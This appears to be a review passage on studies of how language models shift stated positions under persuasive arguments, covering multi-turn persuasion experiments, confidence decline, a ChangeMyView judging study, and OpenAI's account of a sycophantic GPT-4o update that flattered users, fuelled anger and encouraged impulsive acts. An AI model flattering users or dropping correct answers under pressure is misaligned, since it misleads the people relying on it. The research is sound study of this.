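In a persuasion experiment, researchers ask a model a question, show it arguments for the other side, and ask again. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, used another model as the persuader for ten rounds. The questions were moral dilemmas and requests where models disagreed about whether helping was safe. The table shows how often two leading models of the time changed sides and how far they moved from their starting position on a scale from 0 to 100.

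| Type of appeal | GPT-5, changed sides | GPT-5, points moved | Claude Sonnet 4, changed sides | Claude Sonnet 4, points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7% | 29.4 | 27.2% | 19.6 |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 27.0 | 29.3% | 14.8 |
| Endorsement by elites | 64.4% | 31.4 | 15.1% | 13.5 |
| Social norms | 62.9% | 32.7 | 22.4% | 16.0 |
| Values | 60.8% | 35.6 | 22.8% | 14.4 |

The difference between the models is much larger than the differences between appeals. GPT-5 switched sides most often when given information, but appeals to values moved it further on the scale, so which appeal worked best depends on the measure. Each figure comes from only 60 questions asked three times, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

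Reading had less effect than argument. GPT-5 changed its position on 13.5% of political questions after reading long political texts and on 1.7% after researching a topic itself. For Sonnet 4, the figures were 18.4% and 10.6%. The conversations and the reading tasks used different questions, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent.

Taking a position on a moral dilemma also differs from being confident in a fact. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, and a good argument can be a sound reason to change sides. The results show that GPT-5's stated positions were easy to change, but not that it should have kept them.

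**Confidence turn by turn.** In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no questions with known answers, covering general facts, medical research and whether a text was hateful. Over four turns, they gave each model arguments for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each turn, they asked the model for a bare "yes" or "no" and left this exchange out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns.

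Average resistance across the four kinds of argument ranged from 88% for GPT-4o mini on hateful text to 1.5% for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions. Larger models were not always more resistant. Qwen2.5 7B resisted on 61% of the questions about hateful text, compared with 20% for the 72-billion-parameter version. These figures count a question as resisted if the model had it wrong from the start, so they slightly overstate the resistance of weaker models.

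No added tactic worked on every model. Rewriting the arguments to include statistics cut GPT-4o mini's resistance on medical questions from 43% to 28%, but raised Llama 3.2 3B's resistance on general facts from 4% to 19%. Giving the persuader a supervisory role lowered resistance in Llama 3.3 70B and raised it in Mistral 7B. A system prompt that gave GPT-4o mini low self-esteem reduced its resistance on general facts from 84% to 65%, although a remark about the model's character is not evidence about the facts.

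In a second version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence had usually started lower and fallen turn by turn before the change. Experiments that record only changed answers miss this decline. Some decline may be justified because a new argument can contain new information, but four messages from one persuader are not four independent pieces of evidence.

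Asking for confidence also changed the results, lowering average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen2.5 7B's resistance on hateful text fell from 61% to 5%, while Mistral 7B's on general facts rose from 9% to 45%. The request may have made the models easier to persuade, or it may have changed how they reported an answer that the arguments had already affected. Either way, a study that measures confidence during a conversation needs a control in which the model isn't asked for its confidence.

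### Sound arguments and empty ones

None of these studies compares a valid argument with an equally fluent invalid one for the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues argued only for false answers, so their tests don't show whether a model given their remedies would still accept a sound correction. The defences for research agents have the same gap. One of the remedies, an instruction to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments, raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60% to 95%.

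*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) provides indirect evidence from real arguments on r/ChangeMyView, where people who post an opinion mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts. Eight models each played the original poster and judged whether a reply had changed their view in that role.

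The models could barely distinguish the two kinds of reply. The best, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven of the eight models either accepted too many replies or rejected too many. People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post, whereas the models favoured replies that reused it. This resembles the preference for relevance that Wan and colleagues found in much older models.

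Appeals to emotion alone persuaded people in 42% of cases and the models in 24%. The size of this gap is uncertain because only about 1% of replies, or roughly 60, relied on emotion alone. The models tended to give more weight than people did to expertise and personal experience, which is consistent with the experiments on named experts.

A reply that persuades someone isn't necessarily sound, so disagreeing with people is not in itself a mistake. The models were also playing a role, so their verdicts may not reflect how the same arguments would affect their own answers. When the researchers asked them to predict as outside observers whether the poster would be persuaded, all eight accepted far fewer replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong acceptances fell from 37.6% of all its judgements to 8.6%.

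A direct test would use questions with known answers and give the model four kinds of message, all of the same length and tone: a valid and an invalid argument for the right answer, and a strong and a weak argument for a wrong one. The researcher would measure confidence in the same option before and after each message. If a model weighs arguments by their content, the valid argument should change its confidence much more than the invalid one.

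### OpenAI's account of a sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. Its account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

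OpenAI's standard evaluations and its trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy.

The account supports the view that training for approval can make a model more agreeable. The private-grader experiment doesn't contradict this, because a trained habit can persist without an audience. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

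The account also does not report how often a user's false claim changed a factual answer, or how the model's confidence in its answers shifted. The weight-removal experiment by Shapira and colleagues suggested that flattery and factual deference can have different causes.
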